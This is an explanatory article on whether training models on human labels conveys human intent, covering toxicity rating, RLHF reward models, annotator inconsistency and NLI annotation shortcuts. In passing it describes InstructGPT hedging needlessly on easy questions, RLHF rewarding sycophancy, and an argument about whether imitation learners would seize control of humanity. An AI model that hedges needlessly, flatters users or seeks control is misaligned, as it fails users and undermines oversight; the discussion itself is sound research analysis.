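# Does training a model to imitate human labels transmit human intent?

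## What training on human labels is supposed to do

Supervised learning is machine learning from examples that come with answers. For many tasks, people supply the answers. A company pays workers to say which photographs show a dog, which comments are abusive or which of two chatbot replies is better, and a training algorithm then adjusts a model until it gives the same answers. The company usually wants the model to do what its staff had in mind, even on cases nobody labelled, and not just to copy the workers' answers. Much of machine learning assumes that training on the labels conveys this intent to the model. Han, Choe and colleagues (2023) state the assumption in its usual form in *Neglected Free Lunch*, where they write that supervised learning "distills human knowledge into a parametric model".

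News sites can use Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit that shuts down at the end of 2026, to score comments for toxicity. Its page *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is "likely to make someone leave a discussion". Publishers can use the score to warn commenters, help moderators or let readers filter what they see. The *intent* is what the people who commission the labels want the model to do on both labelled and unlabelled cases. Here, they want it to find the comments that drive people away.

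Jigsaw supported a project to turn that wish into data. Crowd workers rated comments from Civil Comments, a commenting platform for news sites that closed in 2017. They saw one comment at a time, without the comment it replied to, and chose "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" or "not toxic" (Yue and Vance, 2026). About two thirds of the comments had four raters, and some had many more. Yue and Vance's paper, *"You" Is Not Toxic*, counts a comment as toxic when at least half of its raters chose one of the two toxic answers. By that rule, 7.6% of the paper's 1.25 million comments are toxic.

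Each of those raters is an *annotator*, a person, usually paid, who labels examples using written guidelines. A *label* is a recorded human judgement about one example, which training treats as the right answer. When several annotators judge the same example, the dataset's users often combine their votes into a single *gold label*, here the majority vote. The *training distribution* is the mix of comments the training examples came from. The *test distribution* is the mix the model is later tested on, often a random sample of the same data. The comments the model receives in use can differ from both.

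Developers usually start with a large network that has been *pretrained* on a great deal of text, typically by learning to predict the next word. They then *fine-tune* it on a smaller dataset, such as the rated comments. The finished model takes a new comment and returns a number, such as 0.8. This number estimates the chance that raters, looking at that comment alone, would have marked it toxic. A moderator will read it more broadly, as the chance that the comment spoils the discussion.

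### What the loss function measures

That narrower reading follows from the mathematics. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower a *loss*, a measure of how far its answers are from the recorded ones. The standard loss for labels is cross-entropy. If the model gives label y the probability q(y|x) on input x, and y is the recorded label, the loss on that example is −log q(y|x). The loss is about 0.01 when the model gives the recorded label a probability of 0.99, and about 4.6 when the probability is 0.01.

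Now let p(y|x) be the probability that the annotation process records label y for input x. The average loss on x is then

−Σ p(y|x) log q(y|x) = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

The term H(p) is the entropy of the labels, which measures how much they vary and does not depend on the model. KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, equals Σ p log(p/q). It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p, so the loss is lowest when q(y|x) = p(y|x). If a quarter of raters would call a comment toxic, a model that predicts 0.25 has an average loss of 0.56 on it, compared with 0.69 for a prediction of 0.5 and 0.79 for a prediction of 0.05.

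A model's best prediction depends on how the labels are recorded. Suppose 40% of all raters would call a comment toxic, and four of them, drawn at random, vote on it. A model trained on single votes should predict a 0.40 probability of "toxic". If the votes are instead combined into one gold label, which is "toxic" when at least two of the four raters say so, the model should predict 0.52, even though the comment and the raters are the same.

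The formula does not include the reason for a label. A rater may mark a comment toxic because it would drive her out of the discussion, because it contains a swear word, or because she is tired and clicking fast. If all three produce the same labels, they produce the same p(y|x) and the same best model. Annotators leave traces of their reasons, but most datasets discard them. Workers labelled ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, by clicking the images in a grid that showed a named object, and the dataset kept only which images they selected. Han and colleagues repeated the labelling for its 1.28 million training images and saved the clicks, including their positions. Where they could check a click against a box drawn around the object, it fell inside the box 82.9% of the time. Classifiers that learned to predict the click's position along with the label generalised better and relied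 less on the background.

The loss also doesn't measure how a model handles inputs outside the training distribution, because it is an average over training inputs. Two models that agree on every comment from that distribution have the same loss, even if they disagree on everything else.

Even on familiar inputs, the result describes an ideal case, because it assumes a search over every possible predictor. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows how a restricted search can fail. In its illustration, half of the examples have label 0 and are spread evenly between −3 and 1 on a line, and the other half have label 1 and are spread evenly between −1 and 3. The probability of label 1 is therefore 0 below −1, one half between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. Logistic regression, a simple classifier, can only produce a smooth S-curve, so even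 its best fit gives badly wrong probabilities.

Large neural networks tend to be better *calibrated*, meaning that of the comments they score at 0.4, about 40% have the label. Błasiok and colleagues prove that a predictor is close to calibrated whenever no simple adjustment of its outputs would lower the loss much, and they think well-trained networks plausibly meet that condition. But calibration only measures agreement with the labels, so a model can be perfectly calibrated even when the raters misjudge the comments.

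### Whose intent

"Human intent" conflates the wishes of at least four parties. In the toxicity task, the commissioner wants to know which comments make people leave. The guideline writer has to turn that into a question with four answer options. The annotator applies her own sense of what is rude and has many comments to label. The end user may be a moderator, a reader who wants a quieter page, or a commenter whose post the filter catches, and these three want different things.

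*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes whose preferences influenced InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned on human judgements. About 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, made the judgements. OpenAI's researchers wrote the contractors' instructions and settled edge cases in a chat room, and its customers sent in the prompts. The contractors had to guess what a customer wanted from the prompt alone. Customers' aims can also conflict with those of their own users, as when a company wants people to spend as long as possible on its platform.

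The guidelines for labeling InstructGPT's training data did not match the researchers' own priorities. Contractors were told to put helpfulness to the user first when labeling that data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, since the researchers say that is what they really care about. An instruction can also have a stronger effect than intended. The researchers had told contractors to reward modesty about what one knows, and they suspect this is partly why InstructGPT hedged on easy questions. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict it accurately.

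### Three ways transmission can fail

*Labels can fail to capture intent.* Perspective defines toxicity by a comment's effect on a discussion, but the Civil Comments raters did not see the discussion. Other researchers later had a subset of the replies rated again by people who could see the comment each reply answered. Yue and Vance use both sets of labels to measure how much more likely a reply is to be toxic when the comment it answers is toxic. The ratio was 2.48 with the original labels and 3.36 with the new ones. What raters can see affects how they label, and a model trained on either set would reproduce that set's labels.

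*There may be no single intent.* *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* studied how different people rate comments. Other things equal, the odds of calling a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ participants as for other participants. They were 0.78 times as high for people who regularly saw others being targeted as for those who did not, possibly because they had grown used to it. A majority vote still gives one answer per comment, and that answer depends partly on who happened to be rating.

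*The learned rule can depart from the annotators' rule on new inputs.* Jigsaw's first toxicity model did well on its test set, and the team had audited the raters' labels for accuracy. But users found that it wrongly flagged comments that mentioned identities. According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, a second audit traced the errors to the training data, where most comments with terms for race, religion or gender were toxic, so the terms themselves predicted the label. The model had learned a *shortcut*, a rule that works on data like the training data and fails elsewhere. Testing on data with the same pattern could not detect it.

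More labels of the same kind repair none of this. They bring q closer to p on the inputs that the dataset already covers.

### From labels to chatbots

Language models go through a longer version of the same process. Pretraining gives them general knowledge and the ability to write fluently. Developers then commonly apply *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which in the standard account has three stages.

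Training starts with *demonstrations*, example answers that annotators write for the model to copy. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for this stage of InstructGPT. This stage requires good answers, but Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

So the next stage collects comparisons. A *preference label* records which of two responses an annotator chose, and a *reward model* learns to predict such labels by giving every response a score r. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

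P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal scores, an annotator is equally likely to prefer either one. A response that leads by one point has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that leads by two points has an 88% chance. Adding ten points to every response changes no prediction, because only the differences between scores matter. The formula also assumes that one number per response is enough to represent annotators' preferences. If most annotators prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a, no set of scores can fit all three preferences.

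The reward model is also an imitator, since developers train it with cross-entropy, using the comparisons as labels. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe it as a model that "imitates these evaluations". The result about p(y|x) therefore applies to it, with the same limits. The InstructGPT reward models imitated fairly well. Ouyang and colleagues trained them on comparisons from four fifths of the contractors, and the models predicted those contractors' choices 72.4% of the time and the remaining fifth's choices 69.6% of the time. Two contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

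Only the last stage, *optimisation*, leaves imitation behind. The language model writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards higher scores, minus a penalty for drifting away from the model that learned from demonstrations:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref).

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the earlier model and β sets the size of the penalty. Nobody supplies a response to copy at this stage. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, which can include sycophancy, meaning agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy.

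The procedure still transmitted a good deal of human intent. Contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. InstructGPT also followed instructions in other languages and answered questions about code, although more than 96% of its training prompts were in English and few involved code. OpenAI illustrated this generalisation with hand-picked examples and did not measure it, but it is the kind of result one would hope to see if the model had learned something like "do what the person asks".

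### Why imitation has the better reputation

Researchers often treat imitation as well understood. Its ideal outcome is known exactly, held-out labels measure the distance to it, and the objective doesn't reward a model for outdoing the people it copies. Imitation is also widely used. *How common is imitation?* (Christiano, 2016) points out that object recognition systems copy human labellers and translation systems copy human translators. Christiano worried that such methods might stop working and be replaced as they were scaled up, not that they would become dangerous. Reinforcement learning looks worse by comparison. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) warns that a reward that only rarely differs from the designers' true goal can still lead to very bad outcomes.

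Cohen and Hutter take the case for imitation furthest in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (AI Magazine, 2025). They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who gained it would accept human extinction. A system that seized control and then let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person on both counts. They conclude that an advanced imitation learner probably wouldn't do this, because it would probably imitate people well.

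The historical premise is weaker than it seems. Nobody has ever been able to take over the world, so history is poor evidence of what people would do if they could. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that few people would accept extinction, which is plausible.

*Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (Krueger, 2019) raises a more direct objection. Human decisions involve planning, so a good imitator has to learn something like a planning process, and it may learn a slightly wrong one, such as one without the human limit on how far ahead to plan. Cohen and Hutter reply that unbounded planning looks nothing like human behaviour, so the training data would be evidence against it, and that an advanced learner would correct a small error that made its predictions worse. Their reply is persuasive where the data distinguish the two planners, but on inputs where both would act alike,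 the loss does not favour either.

The argument's reach is also limited in practice. Cohen and colleagues describe today's leading language models as reinforcement learners kept close to a predictive base model, and the case for pure imitation covers only that base model. The conclusion is also only about extinction, and a comment filter that poses no such risk can still fail the publisher who ordered it. Finally, the argument assumes that the model imitates humans well, even in situations that no human example covers.

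## Whether a label records what the annotator thinks

However well a model imitates people, it learns only from the answers they recorded. Even a careful annotator can record an answer that differs from what she thinks, because her answer depends partly on the question she was asked.

### Asking for a fact or for a judgement

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, asked two groups of people different versions of the same question. They wrote four fictional rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for an apartment building and guidelines for an online forum. Each rule prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. Participants came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks.

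The descriptive group never saw the rule. They said whether each of the three features was present, and the researchers counted a violation if a participant said yes to any of them. The normative group read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then ticked the features that justified their answer. Each setting had 2,000 images or comments, and 20 people per condition labelled each item.

The descriptive group's answers produced more violations in all four settings, even though the rule only prohibits the three features and the two methods should therefore give the same result. The gap was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and pets, and less than 8 points for clothing and comments. The two groups differed significantly on 37.8% of individual meals, but on only 3.5% of comments.

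Missing context does not explain the gap. A third group learned the purpose of the features, for example that the meals should be "healthy and wholesome", but did not see the rule. Their answers still differed from the normative group's. Asking about compliance rather than violation made no significant difference, nor did having participants assess the features before rather than after giving a verdict.

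Simple arithmetic is harder to rule out as an explanation, because the descriptive group had three chances to say yes by mistake, and one mistake was enough for a violation. The normative group marked 11 of the 12 individual features less often, which suggests that more than arithmetic is involved. However, they may have marked fewer features because someone who has already ticked one reason has little need to look for a second. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a verdict could harm someone, but they did not test this.

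The gap also appeared in classifiers trained on each set of labels and tested on new items with normative labels. Those trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and found too many violations. On average, the drop in accuracy equaled that from adding 20% to 40% label noise or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. For forum comments, switching a small model to normative labels raised accuracy by 5.5%, compared with 2.1% from switching to a larger model and keeping the descriptive labels.

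Which labels are better depends on the intent. A school that wants to reproduce people's verdicts should collect verdicts, but one that wants to apply its rule to the letter may think the normative group was too lenient. Problems arise when developers collect one kind of label and use it as the other. Balagopalan and colleagues cite Perspective API as an example, because its labels describe comments but publishers use the scores to enforce rules.

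Developers increasingly use language models as annotators. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) tested nine models on five toxicity datasets that each defined the concept differently. The models labelled fewer examples as toxic when given narrower definitions. But better prompts corrected only 34.8% of their initial errors, and the models did worse when their concept of toxicity differed from the dataset's.

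### Asking about something the annotator cannot see

Sometimes the question is clear but the annotator lacks the information to answer it. In *GoEmotions*, Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020) asked annotators which emotions the writers of 58,000 Reddit comments had expressed. The annotators could choose from 27 emotions or "neutral". They didn't see the author's name or the forum the comment came from. Three people rated each comment, and two more rated it if the first three chose no emotion in common.

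In *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, Kucharski points out that five annotators gave five different answers, ranging from gratitude to excitement and joy, for the comment "Good because I've been waiting since September!" The consensus dataset keeps an emotion if at least two annotators chose it. Only "approval" met that condition, so it became the comment's only label, although three of the five had not chosen it.

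Demszky and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, on their data. It achieved an F1 score of 0.46, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of predicted emotions that are correct) with recall (the share of correct emotions that the model finds). Kucharski then scored the human annotators against the consensus and found that BERT had scored higher than 87% of them. BERT had an advantage because it had learned from thousands of consensus labels what the consensus tends to be, while each annotator gave only her own reading.

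Kucharski argues that a model trained to imitate annotators' labels cannot directly recover what the writer of a text felt. The GoEmotions data can't be used to test that claim because nobody asked the writers what they felt, but two other studies included labels from the writers themselves.

Alvarez-Gonzalez, Kaltenbrunner and Gómez (2021), in *Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection*, used posts from Vent, a social network whose users tag their own posts with an emotion. They trained a model on these tags and asked five readers to label each of 2,640 posts. When the researchers grouped the emotions into nine broad categories, the model predicted the writers' tags slightly better than the readers did, with an F1 of 0.395 against 0.383. It predicted the readers' labels better than the writers' tags, with an F1 of 0.471, although it had never trained on the readers' labels. Part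 of that difference may arise because each post had only one writer's tag but could have several different labels from readers. The result still fits the idea that it is easier to tell from a text how readers will interpret it than what its writer felt.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) test this more directly in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*. They asked 123 social media users to submit their own posts, 729 in all, and label the emotions they had expressed. Against those labels, annotators who shared the user's age group, gender and race reached an average F1 of 0.32. Those who differed from the user on at least two of these traits reached 0.28. Five language models, combined by majority vote, reached 0.40.

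The language models beat the more similar annotators only on recall, at 0.50 against 0.29, while precision was 0.38 for both. The models found more of the authors' emotions by naming more emotions, but the ones they named were wrong just as often as the annotators'. Some of the mismatch may come from authors mislabelling their own emotions, since they were labelling posts up to a year old. But if the goal is to detect what authors feel, a model that perfectly imitates outside annotators will reproduce most of their errors.

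### Asking someone who may have no opinion

Preference labels may not avoid this difficulty, because annotators asked for their own opinions may not have any. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that researchers have worked hard on combining preferences without first checking that annotators' responses are preferences.

Ghafouri and colleagues draw on older research about surveys and decisions. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their answers on several issues barely correlated. Later experiments showed that people choose differently when a treatment is described as having a "90% survival rate" than when it is described as having a "10% mortality rate", although the two mean the same thing. Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' responses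 into four kinds, each with its own test.

| Kind of response | What happens | How to detect it | What to do with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference but answers anyway | Repeat the identical item later; the answers vary widely | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | Reword the item but keep its meaning; the answer changes | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
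| Measurement artefact | The annotator misreads the item or misuses the scale | Change the order of the options, or look for illogical ratings such as a high score for an obvious failure | Fix the task or screen the annotators |
| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real view, though perhaps an unsettled one | Answers stay stable over time and across wordings, and fit the annotator's other views and choices | Use it for training |

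An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass all of these tests, even if the developers meant something else. Finding such cases takes interviews or statistical comparisons between groups of annotators.

Ghafouri and colleagues question preference data only for ambiguous or value-laden judgements, such as whether a reply is harmful or politically neutral. They accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better than another, and that many RLHF tasks are like this.

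### Inconsistent ratings in two datasets

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset (2024)* contains 1,500 people's ratings of chatbot replies, many of them on controversial topics. Ghafouri and colleagues searched it for people who had rated the same reply to the same prompt more than once. In 44 cases, the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

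One annotator rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello", "Hi there! How can I help you today?", 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The researchers call the first set of ratings a non-attitude, because they see no plausible preference behind it, and the second a constructed preference, because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive.

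We can't tell from the 44 cases how common non-attitudes are overall, since the researchers left out repeated ratings that agreed. The classification also depends on their view of which topics people could care about. They classified all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, but they had used the type of content to help decide.

PRISM's procedure suggests more ordinary explanations. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants rated up to four replies to their opening prompt, and the model with the highest score continued the conversation. Because the scores also decided which model continued, the same greeting might score higher beside poor replies than beside good ones. A score of exactly 50 also appears in four of the PRISM examples that Ghafouri and colleagues publish. If the slider started in the middle, some participants may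 have left it there.

The second dataset, *PluriHarms (2026)*, contains Americans' ratings of how harmful prompts are. No annotator rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared seven pairs of similar prompts. For the three pairs they judged equivalent in meaning, an annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of comparisons. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for ways to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

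In the other four pairs, the researchers considered one prompt more harmful, but annotators rated the milder prompt as worse by more than 15 points in 7.9% of comparisons.

A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and some annotators may have lacked the knowledge to recognise the equivalence. An annotator who doesn't know how reactors work could easily mistake the second request for ordinary engineering, even if she has a firm view about helping someone sabotage a reactor.

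### What happens when inconsistent annotators are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues also measured inconsistency across whole themes, such as child harm or privacy. For each annotator and theme they calculated

inconsistency = variance of her ratings within the theme / expected variance of a random set of her ratings.

A value near 1 means that an annotator's ratings within the theme vary as much as her ratings in general. Annotators below the median on this measure rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than those above it. This figure is the gap between the two halves, though the paper's abstract presents it as the effect of filtering out inconsistent annotators. If both halves gave the same number of ratings, removing the inconsistent half would raise the overall mean by only about 6.6 points.

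The paper also reports that filtering flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. This figure comes from simulated votes in which five annotators judge each prompt and a rating of 50 separates harmful from harmless. An appendix reports that the majority label flipped for 17 prompts when only the more consistent annotators voted, and for 11 when only the less consistent ones did.

If the inconsistent ratings are noise, they would not average out, because they lean towards leniency. But some of what is measured as inconsistency may be discernment. Prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in severity, so an annotator who rates teasing a cat as less harmful than torturing it looks less consistent than one who rates every prompt about animal cruelty 100. Yet Ghafouri and colleagues expect annotators to make that distinction in their own paired test. Blanket condemnation would produce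 both low inconsistency and high harm ratings, which is the pattern they found.

The filtered labels are therefore different, but not clearly better. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

### No preference, or a weak one?

An annotator may have a preference even when her answer really changes. Suppose she chooses response A over response B with probability 0.6 each time someone asks. She gives the same answer twice with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, compared with 0.50 if she had no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues treat agreement near 0.5 as a likely sign of non-attitudes, but it would take roughly 5,000 retests to tell these two cases apart reliably from agreement alone.

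The two cases affect training differently. Over many labels, the weak preference gives A a 60% share, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts into a lead of 0.41 points, while having no preference produces no lead.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept part of this objection. They agree that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on it can be reasonable. But they reply that standard noise models do not distinguish this person from someone who has no preference, or from someone whose answers depend on the wording or order of the options. Misleading wording seems a more serious problem than random answers. Random answers to a comparison tend to cancel out across many annotators, but if everyone sees the same misleading wording, adding annotators only repeats its effect.

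There is also some evidence that annotators' preferences are real but noisy. Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 PRISM participants two years later and showed them what they had written in 2023 about how AI should behave. Of these, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences, although people may be quick to endorse their own words. The participants also talked to four new models, then scored and ranked them. The highest-scoring model was also ranked first in 68.8% of trials, compared with 25% expected by chance. Most participants therefore had the same favourite whether they scored or ranked the models, but nearly a third of the time the favourite changed within a single session.

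Developers could learn more about what annotators think by repeating some items and by offering a "no preference" option. Survey researchers have found that adding an "I don't know" option greatly changes the distribution of answers. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget.

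### Whether the annotator's state matters

An annotator's working conditions might also change her preferences, and therefore her answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that raters under prolonged psychological strain may come to prefer responses that offer immediate and unconditional reassurance.

If a fraction f of the labels comes from raters in this state, and the state raises the probability of choosing a reassuring response by δ, the average probability rises from p₀ to p₀ + fδ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, a probability of 50% becomes 53%. Hiring more raters under the same conditions would not remove the shift.

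Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have so far presented a framework without data, and its numbers are illustrative. The evidence that annotation work causes strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, not from comparing chatbot responses. They offer five predictions and an audit that measures how models respond to 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and others neutral. Their planned pilot would apply these measures to three training stages of Tulu 3, an openly available language model.

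The pilot could show that the measures work, but not that raters' strain caused any pattern the measures detect. For example, a model might sound reassuring because its developers wanted it to. To test the hypothesis directly, researchers would need companies' records of what each rater saw and chose over time, or an experiment comparing people's choices under neutral and stressful conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest such experiments, but note that they would need ethical review because they could retraumatise participants.

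## Cues left in datasets by the way they were made

For some datasets, annotators both write and judge the examples. The researchers choose a label, and the annotator writes a sentence to fit it. Almost all the labels can then be correct while the sentences contain cues that make the labels easy to guess.

The best-studied case is *natural language inference* (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Given a premise, such as "Two dogs are running through a field", a model must classify a second sentence, the hypothesis, as definitely true (entailment), possibly true (neutral) or definitely not true (contradiction). Stanford researchers released SNLI in 2015, with about 570,000 sentence pairs whose premises are photo captions. MultiNLI followed in 2018, with about 400,000 pairs and premises from many genres. For both datasets, crowd workers read a premise and wrote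 three hypotheses, one for each label.

The researchers wanted models to compare the two sentences. Without the premise, the question can't be answered, because "There are animals outdoors" could be true, false or uncertain.

### A classifier that never sees the premise

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, treating each as an unordered collection of words and two-word phrases. It correctly labeled 67.0% of SNLI's test items, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI it scored 53.9% on familiar genres and 52.3% on new ones, compared with about 35% for the same baseline.

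These *annotation artefacts* probably come from habits that workers adopted to write quickly. For entailments, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal", and exact numbers with "some" or "at least". For neutral sentences, they added a detail or a purpose that the premise did not mention. For contradictions, they used words like "nobody" and "never", or described someone as sleeping, which rules out most other activities. Sentence length was also correlated with the label. Half of SNLI's hypotheses with 12 or more words were neutral, while about half of those with five or fewer were entailments.

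SNLI's instructions may have taught workers some of these habits. They illustrated the task with the two dogs and gave three model answers:

- **Entailment:** "There are animals outdoors." This drops the number and replaces both nouns with general terms. "Animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words most strongly associated with entailment in SNLI.
- **Neutral:** "Some puppies are running to catch a stick." This adds a purpose, as many of the workers' neutral sentences do.
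- **Contradiction:** "The pets are sitting on a couch." This moves the dogs to an incompatible scene, and "couch" became a sign of contradiction.

Gururangan and colleagues think this example primed the workers, though they did not test that by giving other workers a different one.

They found the telltale words with *pointwise mutual information* (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

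PMI(word, label) = log [p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label))].

The pointwise mutual information (PMI) between a word and a label is log [p(label | word) / p(label)], so it is zero when the word does not change the probability of the label. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2024) analyses part of SNLI, in which 84% of hypotheses containing "sleeping" are contradictions, compared with about a third of all hypotheses. The PMI between "sleeping" and contradiction is therefore ln(0.84/0.333), or about 0.92.

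A word that appeared only ten times, always in contradictions, would score higher, at ln 3 = 1.10, although ten cases are weak evidence. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to every count. This would cut the rare word's score to 0.06 but leave "sleeping" at about 0.8. Even the most revealing words are uncommon, so the classifier's success comes from many cues that each cover a few sentences.

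Gururangan and colleagues then trained three leading models of the time on complete pairs. They called a test item "easy" if the hypothesis-only classifier had labelled it correctly and "hard" if it had not. The best model, DIIN, scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy items and 72.7% on its hard ones. On MultiNLI's familiar genres, it scored 87.6% and 64.1%.

They concluded that the models relied heavily on artefacts. The gap suggests this, but the hypothesis-only classifier gets every hard item wrong by definition. DIIN must therefore have learned a good deal that the classifier had not, most plausibly from the premises. Some easy items may also be easy for a model that reads both sentences properly.

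### Habits of individual writers

Some cues come from one person's style. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied MultiNLI and two question-answering datasets, all written by crowd workers. For one of these, OpenBookQA, only 84 people wrote the 5,457 questions used in the study, and one person wrote 24% of them.

Giving BERT the identity of each example's writer raised its accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MultiNLI. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA also rose, from 53.6% to 55.3%, but this rise was not statistically significant. BERT could also learn to recognise prolific writers from their text, identifying OpenBookQA's most productive writer with an F1 score of 0.8.

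A random test set hides this problem because the people who wrote its questions also wrote training examples. Geva and colleagues therefore tested BERT on OpenBookQA questions from groups of five people whose work was left out of training. Across five such groups, accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower than on random test sets of the same size.

Those people might simply have written harder questions. To check this, the researchers took each question-answering dataset's most productive writers and, for one writer at a time, moved 10% to 30% of that person's questions into the training set. Accuracy on the person's remaining questions quickly rose by 10 to 20 points, which suggests that BERT had needed to learn the writer's style.

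MultiNLI showed little of this effect, perhaps because it is much larger and has 380 writers. But it still contains the cues that Gururangan and colleagues found. Workers who follow the same instructions can develop the same habits, and a test set from new workers will then contain the same cues.

### Tests where the cue gives the wrong answer

To detect a habit that all the writers share, researchers need examples in which the cue misleads. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built a test set called HANS around three rules that would usually work on MultiNLI. A model following any of these rules answers "entailment" when the hypothesis resembles the premise in a particular way.

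| Answer "entailment" if the hypothesis... | Example where this is wrong | Training pairs that support the rule | Pairs that contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| uses only words from the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor." / "The doctor paid the actor." | 2,158 | 261 |
| is an unbroken run of words from the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced." / "The actor danced." | 1,274 | 72 |
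| is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." / "The artist slept." | 1,004 | 58 |

The counts for each rule include those for the narrower rules below it. A model may not learn much even from the 261 exceptions. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could label these correctly by learning a second shortcut about negation.

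McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 sentence pairs from templates so that the rules give the right answer for only half of them. Four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, almost always answered "entailment". They were nearly perfect where the rules worked, but mostly scored below 10% where the rules failed, although guessing would have scored 50%.

BERT scored about 84% on MultiNLI, but 0% on HANS pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". Earlier work suggested that BERT could distinguish subjects from objects, so McCoy and colleagues mainly blame the training data, which did little to train it to use that distinction. Crowd workers also found HANS difficult, averaging 76% accuracy, but they did about equally well whether the rules worked or failed.

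Adding 30,000 similar examples to the training data, an increase of about 8%, fixed most of the errors. BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI rose slightly, from 84.1% to 84.4%. But the added data could create new shortcuts. In one experiment, it included passive premises only in examples where the premise did not entail the hypothesis. BERT then scored 0% on passive premises that did entail the hypothesis, perhaps because it had learned to label every passive premise "not entailment".

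Later models vary widely on such tests. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) report that BERT scores about 52% on HANS after ordinary training on MultiNLI, while RoBERTa, a similar model with more extensive pretraining, scores 74.5%. Yet the fine-tuned baseline models in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) classified 94.7% of HANS pairs as entailment.

Large language models that answer from a prompt can do much better. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) tested the three rules with six sets of items and four styles of prompt. GPT-4 scored between 61% and 100%, while the older GPT-3.5 scored between 9% and 97%. GPT-4 scored lower on items that tested the negation cue (50% to 67%) than on standard items (81% to 86%).

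### Whether models use the cues

A hypothesis-only classifier shows that a dataset contains cues, but a model that sees both the premise and the hypothesis may not use them. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare such a model to a person learning from examples that make cheating possible. She has to cheat if the relevant context is missing, but if she has all the information, she may still learn to do the task properly.

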